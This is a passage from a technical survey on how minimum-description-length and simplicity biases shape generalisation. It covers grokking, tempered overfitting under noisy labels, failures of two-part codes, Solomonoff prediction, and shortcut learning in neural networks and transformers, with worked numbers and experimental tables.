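Weight norm does not measure program length, because doubling every weight in a simple network of rectified linear units without added constants doubles the norm but leaves every prediction the same. DeMoss and colleagues therefore tried to measure description length more directly. They rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The compressed size rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised. Networks without any penalty on complexity never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. These results are consistent with the network replacing a long list with a shorter rule, although a compressed file gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. *Grokking From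 Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also found that several measures of complexity fell together as generalisation arrived, but cautions that this proves nothing about how gradient descent works.

The bit count puts the crossover at far fewer examples than networks have needed in experiments. For modulus 113, a stored example takes 20.5 bits, so a 200-bit rule would be shorter than a list of ten or more examples. The networks of Varma and colleagues needed 800 to 1,000 pairs to keep most of their ability to generalise, and more to acquire it. The rule would have to take about 20,000 bits for the crossover to fall at 1,000 examples.

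Part of the gap may arise because the rule is written in weights rather than code. One line of code can express modular addition, but the trigonometric circuit stores sines and cosines for each of the 113 numbers. With five values of k, that is 1,130 entries in the first layer alone, or about 9,000 bits at eight bits each. Even after compression, the descriptions of DeMoss and colleagues' networks were too long for a generalisation bound to be informative.

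Training time explains some of the rest, because a network can need far more steps to generalise when data are scarce. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the time to grok is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount of data, so 41% more data halves it. The study leaves open whether the boundary between memorising and generalising can be derived from the description lengths of the two solutions.

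## What wrong labels do to the shortest fit, and what averaging repairs

So far every label has been correct. Suppose a short rule gives the right yes-or-no answer for 10,000 inputs, but each recorded answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. About 1,000 labels then contradict the rule. A learner that has to reproduce every label needs a program that contains the rule and a second part, which recognises the exceptions and reverses the rule's answer on them. The program's accuracy on new inputs depends on how that second part works.

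### The cheapest test for an exception

The program can recognise the 1,000 exceptional inputs by storing a list of them. If the first 30 bits of each input distinguish it from the others in the sample, the list takes 30,000 bits. A new input almost never matches an entry, so the program nearly always follows the rule and the wrong labels do little harm.

There is a much shorter test. Imagine a numbered supply of random-looking functions, known as hash functions, each of which marks 10% of all possible inputs. The chance that a given function marks exactly the 1,000 inputs with wrong labels, and none of the other 9,000, is

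0.1^1,000 × 0.9^9,000 ≈ 2^(−4,690).

One of the first 2^4,690 or so functions will therefore probably do it, and writing down its number takes about 4,690 bits, less than a sixth of the length of the list. For n examples and a noise rate ε (the fraction of wrong labels), the number takes about n × H(ε) bits, where

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1−ε) log₂(1−ε)

is the binary entropy. H(0.1) is 0.469.

The learner chose this function only for how it marks the 10,000 training inputs. The function also marks a random 10% of all other inputs, and the program reverses the rule's answer on each of them. Errors in the training labels therefore make the program wrong on 10% of new inputs.

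Manoj and Srebro (2023) turn this reasoning into a theorem in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*. They prove that a supply of functions with the right properties exists, though they know of no explicit way to construct one. Their program finds it by going through all possible supplies in a fixed order and stopping at the first that works. The search would take impractically long, but its code is short, so the shortest fitting program is at most about n × H(ε) bits longer than the rule, plus a few terms that grow logarithmically.

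The shortest program must behave like this one too. Anyone who has the inputs and the rule can use a fitting program to work out which labels were wrong, so the program must contain about n × H(ε) bits of information about the errors. The shortest program is hardly longer than that. If it departed from the rule on 10% of the training inputs but only 2% of new ones, an input on which it departed would be more likely to come from the training sample, so the program would also contain information about which inputs were in the sample. It is too short to contain that as well, so its rate of departure on new inputs must be close to 10%.

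Manoj and Srebro's inequality makes "close" precise. If the program is on average k bits longer than n × H(ε), then the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure, in bits, of how far apart two probabilities are) between ε and the average rate of departure on new inputs is at most k/n. With 10% noise and an excess of 1,000 bits, that rate is between about 7% and 14% for 100,000 examples, and between about 9% and 11% for a million.

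### The limiting error

If new labels contain the same noise, the program can disagree with one in two ways. Either the label is wrong and the program follows the rule, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9, or the label is right and the program departs from the rule, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1. The total is 18%. In general, the error rate of the shortest fitting program approaches

2ε(1−ε)

as the number of examples grows. The rule itself would have an error rate of 10%, and no further data will close the gap. Measured against correct labels, the program is wrong on 10% of inputs and the rule on none. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has a similar limit, because the copied label and the new one can each be wrong.

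The formula applies only when label errors are independent of the input. Manoj and Srebro describe a case where they are not, and fitting every label does not increase the error on new inputs. Suppose the labels are decided by coin toss on 20% of inputs and are correct on the other 80%. Even the best predictor is wrong on 10% of all inputs, and so is the shortest fitting program, because every guess at a coin toss is equally good.

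For an arbitrary pattern of errors, they have only an upper limit, which comes from the Occam bound. With 0.469 bits of program per example, the form of that bound for exact fits gives an error rate of at most 0.469 × ln 2, or 33%. A slightly sharper version replaces this with

1 − 2^(−H(ε)),

which is 28%.

| Noise rate | Limit when errors are independent of the input | Upper limit for any pattern of errors |
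|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 32.0% | 39.4% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 49.0% |

Both columns stay below 50%, so the shortest fit still does better than guessing. Researchers call this "tempered" overfitting, rather than "benign" (no lasting harm) or "catastrophic" (no better than chance). Manoj and Srebro do not know whether any pattern of wrong labels can push the shortest program's error rate above the middle column. One candidate is a short rule whose chance of a wrong label varies from input to input in a way that only a very long program could compute.

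### The smallest network that fits noisy labels

Manoj and Srebro's program takes impossibly long to run, so we can't draw conclusions from it about a learner that looks for the fastest program or the smallest neural network. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved the same two limits for networks. Each neuron in their networks adds up some of the signals from the layer below, may reverse the sign of the sum, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. Every weight is 0 or 1 and takes one bit, so the number of weights closely approximates the description length. A small "teacher" network of the same type produces the correct labels, and noise then reverses some of them.

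The difficult step was building a network that picks out the reversed labels with only about n × H(ε) weights, which is close to the minimum possible. This network has 14 layers and works much like the numbered hash function. Running the teacher alongside it, and adding two layers to reverse the teacher's answer where necessary, gives a 16-layer network that fits every label. The smallest 16-layer network that fits every label has at most as many weights as this one, so Manoj and Srebro's information argument also applies to it.

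Harel and colleagues obtained the same limits for a network with random weights that happens to fit all the labels. The network can have far more weights than there are examples. A single setting switches off an unneeded neuron, and the weights leading into that neuron can then take any value. A wide network is therefore much more likely to fit by chance than you would expect from its number of weights.

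The theorem applies only if the number of examples, n, is large compared with d² log d, where d is the number of input bits, but small enough that the same input is unlikely to appear twice with opposite labels. For random 100-bit inputs, n must be much larger than about 66,000 and far smaller than 10^15. The layers must also be wider than about n^(3/4) neurons, which Harel and colleagues concede may be impractical for real data sets.

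The restriction to one-bit weights matters more. If each weight can take Q values, their upper limit for arbitrary errors becomes 1 − Q^(−H(ε)). At 10% noise, the limit is 48% when Q is 4 and above 50% when Q is 5 or more, so it gives no information about networks with ordinary 16-bit weights. However, they point out that in earlier experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, the test error of trained networks rose with the noise rate much as the formula for independent errors predicts.

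### When the two-part code picks the wrong classifier

A two-part code can keep the rule and use extra bits to identify the labels that contradict it, instead of fitting the wrong labels. There are about 2^4,684 ways to choose 1,000 labels out of 10,000, so identifying the wrong ones takes about 4,684 bits, almost as many as the number of the hash function takes. The rule with its list of errors is shorter than the exact fit, but only by a few bits plus the length of the code that generates the functions.

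This small margin is enough when the label errors are independent of the input. The error rate of the two-part code then eventually falls to the noise rate, an earlier result that Zhu and Srebro (2025) recall in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*. This may take many examples, because no fixed number is enough for every description language and every source of data.

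With other kinds of error, the two-part code can fail for ever. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, prove this with an infinite list of classifiers. Every input is a long series of yes/no features, and each classifier simply returns one of them. With suitable numbers, the construction works as follows:

- Classifier 0 is wrong on 20% of inputs, at random.
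- All the other classifiers are wrong on 35% of inputs. On the 70% of inputs that are "hard", each of them gives the right answer with probability one half, independently of the rest. On the 30% that are "easy", all of them are right.

A sample of 10,000 examples contains about 7,000 hard ones. Each inferior classifier gets all of these right with probability 2^(−7,000), so one of the first 2^7,000 or so is likely to fit the whole sample, and writing down its number takes about 7,000 bits. Classifier 0 takes only a few bits to name, but it makes about 2,000 errors. Recording them takes about 7,219 bits, since H(0.2) is about 0.722 bits per example. The two-part code therefore selects an inferior classifier, which will be wrong on 35% of new inputs.

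More data does not help. This classifier makes about 3,500 errors on the next 10,000 examples, so the learner drops it. But another classifier, much further down the list, fits all 20,000. It takes about 14,000 bits, compared with 14,438 for classifier 0, so the margin in favour of the wrong choice has doubled.

The same thing happens whenever the inferior classifiers' error rate is below H(μ)/2, where μ is the error rate of the best classifier. The largest gap this construction allows is 16 percentage points, at μ = 20%. Grünwald and Langford show that Bayesian prediction fails too, although it averages over all the classifiers. Almost all the weight goes to inferior classifiers, which are unreliable on the same hard inputs. In the Bayesian version of the example, each is wrong on slightly more than half of those inputs, so a vote among them does no better than any one of them.

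This failure requires a very rich set of classifiers, because with a finite set the best one is eventually chosen. The description lengths must also grow slowly. In the example, describing classifier k takes about log₂ k bits, roughly the length of the number k in binary. If it took twice as many, the inferior classifier's error rate would have to be below H(μ)/4. That bound is 18% for μ = 20%, so the construction would no longer produce a worse classifier at that noise rate, though it still would at 10%.

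Finally, the way the two-part code counts errors must be wrong for the data. The code treats errors as equally likely on every input and unrelated to anything else, but in the example the other features contain information about which of classifier 0's answers are wrong. Grünwald and Langford argue that this kind of mismatch is normal in practice, since people who build classifiers seldom know how the errors arise. Their example is artificial, but it shows that having plenty of data is not enough to make the two-part code safe.

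### A heavier penalty on length

In the example, the inferior classifier buys a perfect fit with 7,000 bits of description. A learner that charges more for length will not accept that trade. Grünwald and Langford prove that the following rule always approaches the lowest error rate available. It minimises

training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln n) / 2n),

where P is the classifier's prior weight. The square root comes from a version of the Occam bound for programs that do not fit perfectly. If classifier 0 has a prior weight of 0.1, its total for 10,000 examples is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. The total for the inferior classifier is 0 + 0.49, so the learner keeps classifier 0.

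Zhu and Srebro worked out what happens for the whole range of penalties. Their learner minimises

λ × (description length) + n × H(training error),

so λ = 1 is the ordinary two-part code, and λ close to 0 is the shortest exact fit. For each λ, they found the highest limiting error rate that any description language and any source of data can produce, given that a classifier with a particular error rate and a short description exists. For λ up to 1, it is 1 − 2^(−H(ε)/λ), where ε is now the error rate of that classifier. Their formula gives the following values for ε = 10%.

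| Penalty λ | Worst limiting error |
|---|---|
| 0, or shrinking towards 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 27.8% |
| 2 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 11.0% |
| grows with n, but more slowly than n/log n | 10% |
| more than 10 times n | 50% |

At λ = 1 the worst case equals Manoj and Srebro's upper limit for the shortest exact fit. For an error rate of 20% it is 39.4%, somewhat higher than the 36.1% that Grünwald and Langford's construction can approach. The first row is consistent with the earlier result that the shortest exact fit stays below 50%, because that result is for a general-purpose programming language, which can always express the good rule together with a hash function. In a badly chosen list of classifiers, the only ones that fit the sample may be wrong almost everywhere else.

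No fixed penalty λ brings the error down to 10%, so λ has to increase with the amount of data, n. Zhu and Srebro show that a penalty proportional to √n works, and that the excess error then shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If the penalty grows as fast as n, the learner may never choose a good classifier, because the penalty on its length can outweigh its better fit to the data.

A heavy penalty can also delay learning considerably when the rule is long. Suppose the rule is 1,000 bits long and the data has 10% noise. Under this formula, the rule's score is 1,000λ + 0.469n bits, while always giving the same answer, which is wrong half the time, has a score of n bits. The rule's score becomes the lower of the two after about 1,900 examples if λ = 1, but only after about 3.5 million if λ = √n.

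The best penalty is smaller for longer rules, but the learner does not know how long the rule is. It can try several penalties and compare the results on held-out examples. Grünwald and Langford's square root also helps, because it rises less steeply for long programs. With 10,000 examples, their formula gives the 1,000-bit rule a total of 0.10 + 0.19 = 0.29, below the 0.5 for a constant answer.

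### Counting all the programs that fit

Each of these learners ends up with a single program and ignores the others. The weighted vote uses them all. Suppose that one 20-bit program fits the data and outputs 1 for the next input, while 256 programs of 25 bits also fit and output 0. The weight for 1 is 2^(−20). The weight for 0 is

256 × 2^(−25) = 2^(−17),

so the vote goes 8 to 1 against the shortest program, and the probability of a 1 is only 1/9.

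The 256 programs may be different rules that happen to agree on this input, or a single rule written in 256 ways, for example a 17-bit program followed by 8 bits that don't affect its output. A learner that looks only at the shortest program treats this single rule as 25 bits long, but the rule has the weight of a 17-bit program in the vote.

Averaging also removes the extra errors that come from fitting wrong labels exactly. If the learner allows numbers a little longer than the shortest, many hash functions mark the right 1,000 training inputs. These functions mark different new inputs. Only about 10% of them mark any given new input, so about 90% of the vote's weight goes to the rule's answer. A learner that goes with the majority follows the rule on new inputs and has an error rate of 10% instead of 18%. Manoj and Srebro describe the shortest fit as behaving like a single random draw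 from the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, and a vote averages over many such draws.

### Solomonoff's bound on total error

If a program of L bits generates a whole sequence without noise, a learner that predicts each symbol in turn by weighted majority vote makes at most L mistakes, however long the sequence is. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted wrongly, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−L), the weight of the program that generates the sequence, so it can halve at most L times.

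A learner that follows the shortest fitting program has no such protection. Each wrong prediction may eliminate only the program that made it. Up to 2^L programs can be as short as the target or shorter, and in the worst case the learner has to go through nearly all of them.

Solomonoff proved a bound in 1978 that also covers random sources. At each step, take the difference between the vote's probability for each possible next symbol and the true probability, square it, and add up the squares. The expected total over all steps, however many there are, is at most

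ln(1/w) = L × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 L,

where w = 2^(−L) is the prior weight of the true source. The bound is linear in the length of the target. For a 100-bit source the total is at most 69. The number of steps at which any of the vote's probabilities is wrong by more than 0.1 is then, on average, below 7,000, even if the sequence goes on for ever.

Sterkenburg gives the main step of the proof in a form that holds for every individual sequence. The probability that the vote assigns to a sequence is a sum over all sources in the pool, and one term is w times the probability under the true source. The vote's probability is therefore at least 2^(−L) times the true one, so its total log loss (the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the symbols that occurred) exceeds that of the true source by at most L bits. A standard inequality then turns the resulting limit on expected log loss into one on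 squared error.

### What following the single best program costs

Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, derived the corresponding bound for a learner that uses only the best two-part explanation. For each possible next symbol, this learner finds the best single explanation of the data with that symbol added, and it sets its probabilities in proportion to the weights of these explanations. The expected total squared error is at most

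1/w + ln(1/w) = 2^L + 0.69 L.

For a 10-bit source, this is 1,031, compared with 7 for the vote. For a 100-bit source it is more than 10^30.

Poland and Hutter show that, apart from a constant factor, this bound cannot be improved in general. In their example, all programs have equal weight. Suppose there are 1,024 of them. One outputs only 1s, which is the true sequence. Each of the others outputs some number of 1s and then only 0s, with no 1s for the first program, one for the second, two for the third, and so on. At each of the first 1,023 steps, exactly one of the programs that still fit predicts a 0. The learner compares the best program that predicts 0 with the best one that predicts 1. They have the same weight, so it gives each symbol a probability of one half. Its squared error is 1/2 at every one of these steps, or about 511 in total. The vote depends on how many programs predict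 each symbol, so at the first step it gives 0 a probability of only 1/1,024. Its total squared error over the whole sequence is about 1.3.

The usual practice in machine learning is simpler still. Poland and Hutter point out that fitting a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, then predicting with that network alone, is an approximate search for the single best explanation. In their example, a learner that picked one program and broke ties badly would always choose the program about to switch to 0, so it would be wrong 1,023 times in a row.

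The gap closes if the examples are independent and the labels correct, because the Occam bound then gives the shortest fitting program a guarantee linear in the target's length. Under these conditions, a program with a high error rate is likely to fail early. In Poland and Hutter's example, by contrast, every false program is perfect up to a certain step and useless afterwards. The gap also disappears at any step where one program has more than half of the remaining weight, since the majority answer is then that program's answer.

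Poland and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the single best explanation's probabilities still converge to the true ones with probability one, as long as the true source is in the pool. This agrees with Vitányi and Li's result for long sequences. The exponential bound limits the errors made before that point. Even a good approximation to the full vote takes a lot of computation, so it would be useful to know in advance which problems have a small gap. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* studies this question.

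### Where averaging does not help

Solomonoff's bound on squared error requires the true source to be in the pool. When it is not, Sterkenburg's inequality still holds, so the vote's log loss is at most a constant worse than that of any predictor in the pool. But a low log loss does not guarantee few wrong answers, which is how Bayesian prediction can fail in Grünwald and Langford's example. Classifier 0 has a 20% error rate and a log loss of 0.722 bits per example, and the vote's loss is hardly higher. A wrong answer given with a probability just over one half adds only about one bit, so in principle the vote could be wrong on as many as 72% of examples without exceeding its limit. Grünwald and Langford prove that H(μ) is an upper limit on the long-run error rate of Bayesian prediction. For μ = 10% this limit is 47%, barely better than guessing, although their construction reaches only 23%.

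Averaging corrects mistakes that differ from one program to another, such as the marks of different hash functions, but not mistakes that nearly all the heavily weighted programs share. A shortcut that is shorter than the intended rule produces a mistake of the second kind.

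## When a shortcut is shorter than the intended rule

A learner can choose the wrong rule even when it has plenty of correctly labelled examples. Yang and colleagues give the example of a rule that accepts a binary string if it consists of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s (0^n1^n, for n ≥ 1). Suppose the training data are all 31 strings of up to four digits, including the empty string. The intended rule accepts only 01 and 0011. A program that lists these two strings also gets all 31 right, but it rejects 000111 and every longer string of the same form.

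The list may well be the shorter program. In Python, the test

`x in("01","0011")`

has 17 characters, while a compact test for the full pattern,

`n=len(x)//2;""<x=="0"*n+"1"*n`

has 29. If the training data include all strings of up to six digits, the list also needs 000111 and grows to 26 characters, which is still shorter. With strings of up to eight digits it has 37 characters, and the intended rule becomes the shorter of the two.

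The two-string list is right on every input in the domain, so its in-domain error rate is zero, the best result any guarantee could provide. More examples eventually make a stored list of sums too long, but they wouldn't lengthen the two-string list, because a million more samples of up to four digits would only repeat the same 31 strings.

In Yang and colleagues' other example, the shortcut is a simpler rule rather than a list. Each input is a graph with two marked points. In training, the points are either exactly opposite each other on one ring or on two separate rings. The intended rule checks whether the points are opposite each other on the same ring. The shortcut checks only whether a path connects them, and it fits all the training data. Larger rings would not help here, because the two rules agree on rings of every size. The learner would need a graph in which the points are connected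 but not opposite.

Averaging over programs does not help either. In the weighted vote, a shortcut that is d bits shorter than the intended rule outweighs it by 2^d to 1, and in-domain examples never change this ratio because both programs predict all the labels correctly. Longer versions of the intended rule add to its weight, but the shortcut has longer versions too. A single example from outside the domain can eliminate the shortcut whatever its weight, as the label of 000111 does for the two-string list. Solomonoff's limit on the total number of mistakes still applies, but it assumes that the learner finds out the correct answer after each mistake, which no longer happens once training has ended.

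### Training on longer strings

The obvious remedy for 0^n1^n is to train on longer strings. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) ask how long the strings need to be. Their learner sees every string up to length N with its correct label and returns the simplest rule that fits. If every program in the language halts on every input, some N is always enough. They adapt this result from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work. Only finitely many programs are at least as simple as the intended rule, and each one that computes something else is wrong on some string. Once N is large enough to include such a string for each of them, the learner must return a program that computes the intended rule.

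The size of N depends on the kind of rule. A finite automaton reads a string one digit at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For an automaton with c states, strings of up to 2c−2 digits are enough. With ten states, that means all 524,287 strings of up to 18 digits. Chen and colleagues also study rules that compare the number of 1s in a string with its length. These rules are related to what transformers can compute. If the coefficients in the comparison are whole numbers no larger than T, a length of the order of T² is enough.

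No finite automaton can recognise 0^n1^n, because it would have to count higher than its number of states. A linear context-free grammar can generate these strings by rewriting symbols, with one rule that replaces S with 0S1 and another that replaces S with 01. For grammars of this type, no algorithm can compute a sufficient N from the length of the grammar. If one could, it would be possible to decide whether any two such grammars produce the same strings by comparing them up to length N, but no algorithm can decide this.

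Individual grammars may still be easy to learn. The two productions for 0^n1^n have five symbols on their right-hand sides, while a grammar that lists 01 and 0011 has six. A learner that uses grammars would therefore find the intended rule from strings of up to four digits, but one that uses Python may not.

These limits also apply to learners that do not prefer simple rules. If two rules agree on every string up to length N, no learner can tell from those strings which rule produced the labels. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over targets of a given complexity, no other method can succeed with shorter strings than choosing the simplest fit. A learner that preferred general patterns would get 0^n1^n right, but it would be wrong whenever the labels came from a list of two strings. A learner also can't tell from the data when it has seen enough, because a list of all the strings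 accepted so far always fits.

### Restricting what the learner reads

Longer inputs are not always available, and for the rings they would not help. Yang and colleagues study another remedy, hiding everything the intended rule does not use. They test it on a language model, a network that writes text one token (here a digit, name or symbol) at a time. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes all its intermediate steps into one growing sequence and reads the whole sequence before choosing each token. A recursive model starts a separate sequence for every subproblem and passes only the answer back. For example, to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) with arithmetic modulo 10, the model has to double 2, square the result and add 1, which gives 7. While the recursive model works on double(2), its current sequence does not contain the rest of the expression.

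An observation function Π takes the complete sequence x and returns Π(x), the part the model may read. Applying it again changes nothing, so Π(Π(x)) = Π(x). In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model may read the whole sequence, so Π(x) = x. In recursion, Π(x) is the sequence for the current subproblem. The intended rule uses only Π(x), so it gives the same answer for x and Π(x).

Reading more context than necessary does little harm in-domain. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with the full context can identify the relevant part and apply the recursive model's rule to it. This requires a constant number of extra layers and increases the parameter count by at most a constant factor, so the Occam bound increases by roughly the same factor.

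The extra context can do harm out of domain. Suppose a rule r reads the complete sequence, fits all the training data, and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the visible part. By the theorem, r must depend on irrelevant context. Specifically, for some training sequence x, r is right on x but gives a different, wrong answer when it receives Π(x) alone.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that r(Π(x)) = r(x) for every training sequence x. Then r gives all the right answers from the visible parts alone, so r can itself serve as a fitting rule that reads only the visible part. But r is, by assumption, shorter than every such rule. The model therefore fails on a subproblem that it solved in training, just because the surrounding text is missing.

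A model can also fail in this way when the theorem's condition does not hold. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the intended rule takes one bit if it reads only the visible part, but three bits if it reads the full context, because it also has to find the relevant part. A rule that depends on irrelevant context takes two bits. The learner with the full context therefore chooses this rule over the three-bit version of the intended rule, while the recursive learner has the one-bit version.

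Adding each subproblem to the training data as a separate example prevents the theorem's condition from holding, because r must then get those examples right too. But r may still give a wrong answer when the same subproblem appears in another context.

Hiding the context solves the problem for familiar subproblems. A rule that reads only the visible part of the input, Π(x), must give the same answer whatever surrounds that part, a property called invariance. If the rule was right on a subproblem in training, it will be right on that subproblem everywhere, regardless of the rule's length. This guarantee does not cover new subproblems, and someone has to know in advance which part of the input is relevant.

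### Longer traces and planted shortcuts

Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of model on arithmetic expressions modulo 10. The expressions combine simple functions such as "add" and "square" with functions that call themselves, such as "factorial", so a short expression can require a long calculation. Both models were six-layer transformers with about 10.65 million parameters, trained on the same expressions. The recursive model needed fewer training examples to do well on new expressions from the same distribution, but with enough data both models got almost all of them right.

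In the next experiment, the models trained on written-out calculations (traces) of at most 595 tokens, then had to evaluate expressions with longer traces.

| Trace length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive model | Full-context model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | at least 99.6% | at least 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
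| 2.5–3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3–5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On traces more than twice as long as those in training, the full-context model did no better than guessing one of ten digits. The recursive model's accuracy fell mainly on the longest traces, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. When expressions with such subproblems are excluded, its accuracy in the last row rises to 85.0%.

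This collapse is weak evidence for shortcuts. Each model has a separate learned vector for every position in its sequence, and the vectors for positions beyond the training length were never trained. The full-context model uses these untrained vectors on any longer trace. The recursive model restarts its position count with every subproblem, so it rarely uses them. The full-context model could therefore fail on long traces even if it had learned the intended rule. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors alone do not show what the model learned.

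Their last experiment gives much better evidence, because they planted the shortcuts themselves. In the "copy" case, the expression adds two numbers. The first is the result z of a long inner calculation, squared twice. In training, they always choose the second number so that the answer equals z. If z is 3, for example, squaring it twice gives 81, which is 1 modulo 10, so the second number is 2 and the answer is 3. A model with the full context can find z in the trace and copy it. The recursive model has only the 1 and the 2 at this point, and it cannot work out z from the 1, because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when squared twice.

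Outside the training domain, the second number is random. If it is 5, the right answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. The full-context model got 100% of answers right in-domain and 7.0% outside, where 92.7% of its answers were the copied number. The other five cases gave similar results. Each figure is based on 300 test expressions.

| Planted shortcut | Recursive model, out-of-domain | Full-context model, out-of-domain | Full-context answers that follow the shortcut |
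|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the inner result | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| Copy a hidden intermediate number | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Add the first three inner results | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| Add the last three inner results | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| Add the positions of inner results equal to 0 | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Check whether the answer's position is odd or even | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

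In-domain, the full-context model's accuracy was at least 99.7% in every case. The question in the last row has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 9.7% means the model was systematically following the wrong rule.

The table's comparison between the two models favours the recursive model, because Yang and colleagues chose shortcuts that relied on information hidden from it. They left out variants in which the visible part reveals the hidden number, because the recursive model can learn the same shortcut there. The experiment shows that hiding a misleading signal works if somebody has already identified it.

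### Networks that ignore better features

Networks can also rely on the simplest feature when they would do better to use others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* using artificial data. Each example consisted of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict the label. For the first number, a single threshold separated the two classes. For each of the others, the classes alternated in five bands, so a rule based on it needed four thresholds. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes, which is not the same as program length.

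The trained networks used only the first number. When Shah and colleagues shuffled that number among the test examples, the networks did no better than chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect. The same happened with 249 banded numbers and one simple one. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple number was missing.

Images gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it could not use the digit. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the experiment with pictures from ten classes and again found that the network relied mainly on the digits. The paper also reports some evidence that a network loses its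 other features once the simple ones are enough to fit the training data.

Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks did not remove the problem, because the networks all relied on the same feature. The weighted vote should fail in the same way when a shortcut has most of the weight. Adversarial training, which adds slightly altered examples designed to fool the network, did not help either.

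In another experiment, the simple number predicted the label only 95% of the time, while all the others, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. The networks still did not use the bands, and their accuracy on new examples was about 95%, even after an extensive search over training settings. Simplicity bias therefore reduced accuracy even on examples from the same distribution as the training data. A two-part code could also rely on the simple number alone, but a learner that must fit the training data exactly could not.

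### Shortcuts with exceptions

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict when a network will abandon a shortcut of this kind. The expected cost of a rule p on N examples is

L(p) + N × h(p),

where L(p) is the description length of the rule and h(p) is the average number of bits needed to encode a label with its help. On a graph of cost against N, each rule is a straight line. A simple but unreliable rule starts low and rises steeply, while a complex but accurate one starts high and rises slowly. If rule B is longer than rule A but predicts better, it becomes cheaper when

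N = (L(B) − L(A)) / (h(A) − h(B)).

For example, suppose a shortcut is right on 75% of the training examples, and the intended rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes H(0.25) = 0.81 bits per label, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description after about 1,200 examples. If only 2% of the examples contradict the shortcut, this takes about 7,100 examples, and at 0.1% it takes about 88,000. If none contradict it, the shortcut's description stays shorter however many examples there are, as with 0^n1^n in a domain of short strings.

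This account could also explain Shah and colleagues' 95% case. The simple number carried no information on 10% of the examples, so relying on it added about 0.1 bits per label to the total description. If the rule for the bands were 1,000 bits longer, using it would not shorten the total until there were about 10,000 examples, even if a network trained on the bands alone could learn them from far fewer. In that case, more data would have changed the result.

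Marty and colleagues tested their theory with handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was below 5, and the intended rule used the digit's shape. The images came from two environments. In the first, digits labelled "small" were green and those labelled "large" were red. In the second, the colours were reversed. In scenario A, three quarters of the images came from the first environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when they had few training images and switched to shape when they had more.

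The mixture of environments matters as much as the amount of data. Adding images from the less common environment creates more exceptions to the shortcut, so the network stops using it sooner. If both environments are equally common, colour alone does not predict the label. Varied data can therefore remove a shortcut that more data of the same kind would leave in place.

In scenario B, more data made the network less reliable. The environments were equally common, but 15% of the labels did not match the digit, so the shape rule could be at most 85% accurate. Each image also had a "watermark" at its edge, a column of black and white pixels drawn from 50 random patterns for one environment and 50 for the other. A network that recognised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then read the label from the colour, even when the label did not match the digit. This rule is longer than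 the intended one, so it is not a shortcut, but it fits the training data perfectly. It fails when the link between watermark, colour and label changes.

The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate number of images, but switched to the watermark and colour when trained on many more. Here, a preference for short descriptions favoured the intended rule until there was enough data for the longer rule's better fit to outweigh its extra length.

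Together, the two scenarios imply a range of data sizes over which the intended rule gives the shortest total description. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits plus 0.9 bits per label, the intended rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.6 bits per label, and a complex rule that identifies the environment takes 10,000 bits and nothing per label. The total lengths in bits are as follows.

| Examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Complex rule |
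|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **1,000** | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,100 | **7,000** | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 18,100 | 13,000 | **10,000** |

The intended rule gives the shortest total description when there are between 3,000 and 15,000 examples. With different assumed values it may never do so, because the complex rule can overtake the shortcut before the intended rule does.

Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of training data can therefore act as a safeguard. This would require knowing roughly where the window lies. Accuracy on in-domain test data does not show when the network is leaving the window, and in scenario B it improves as the network leaves.

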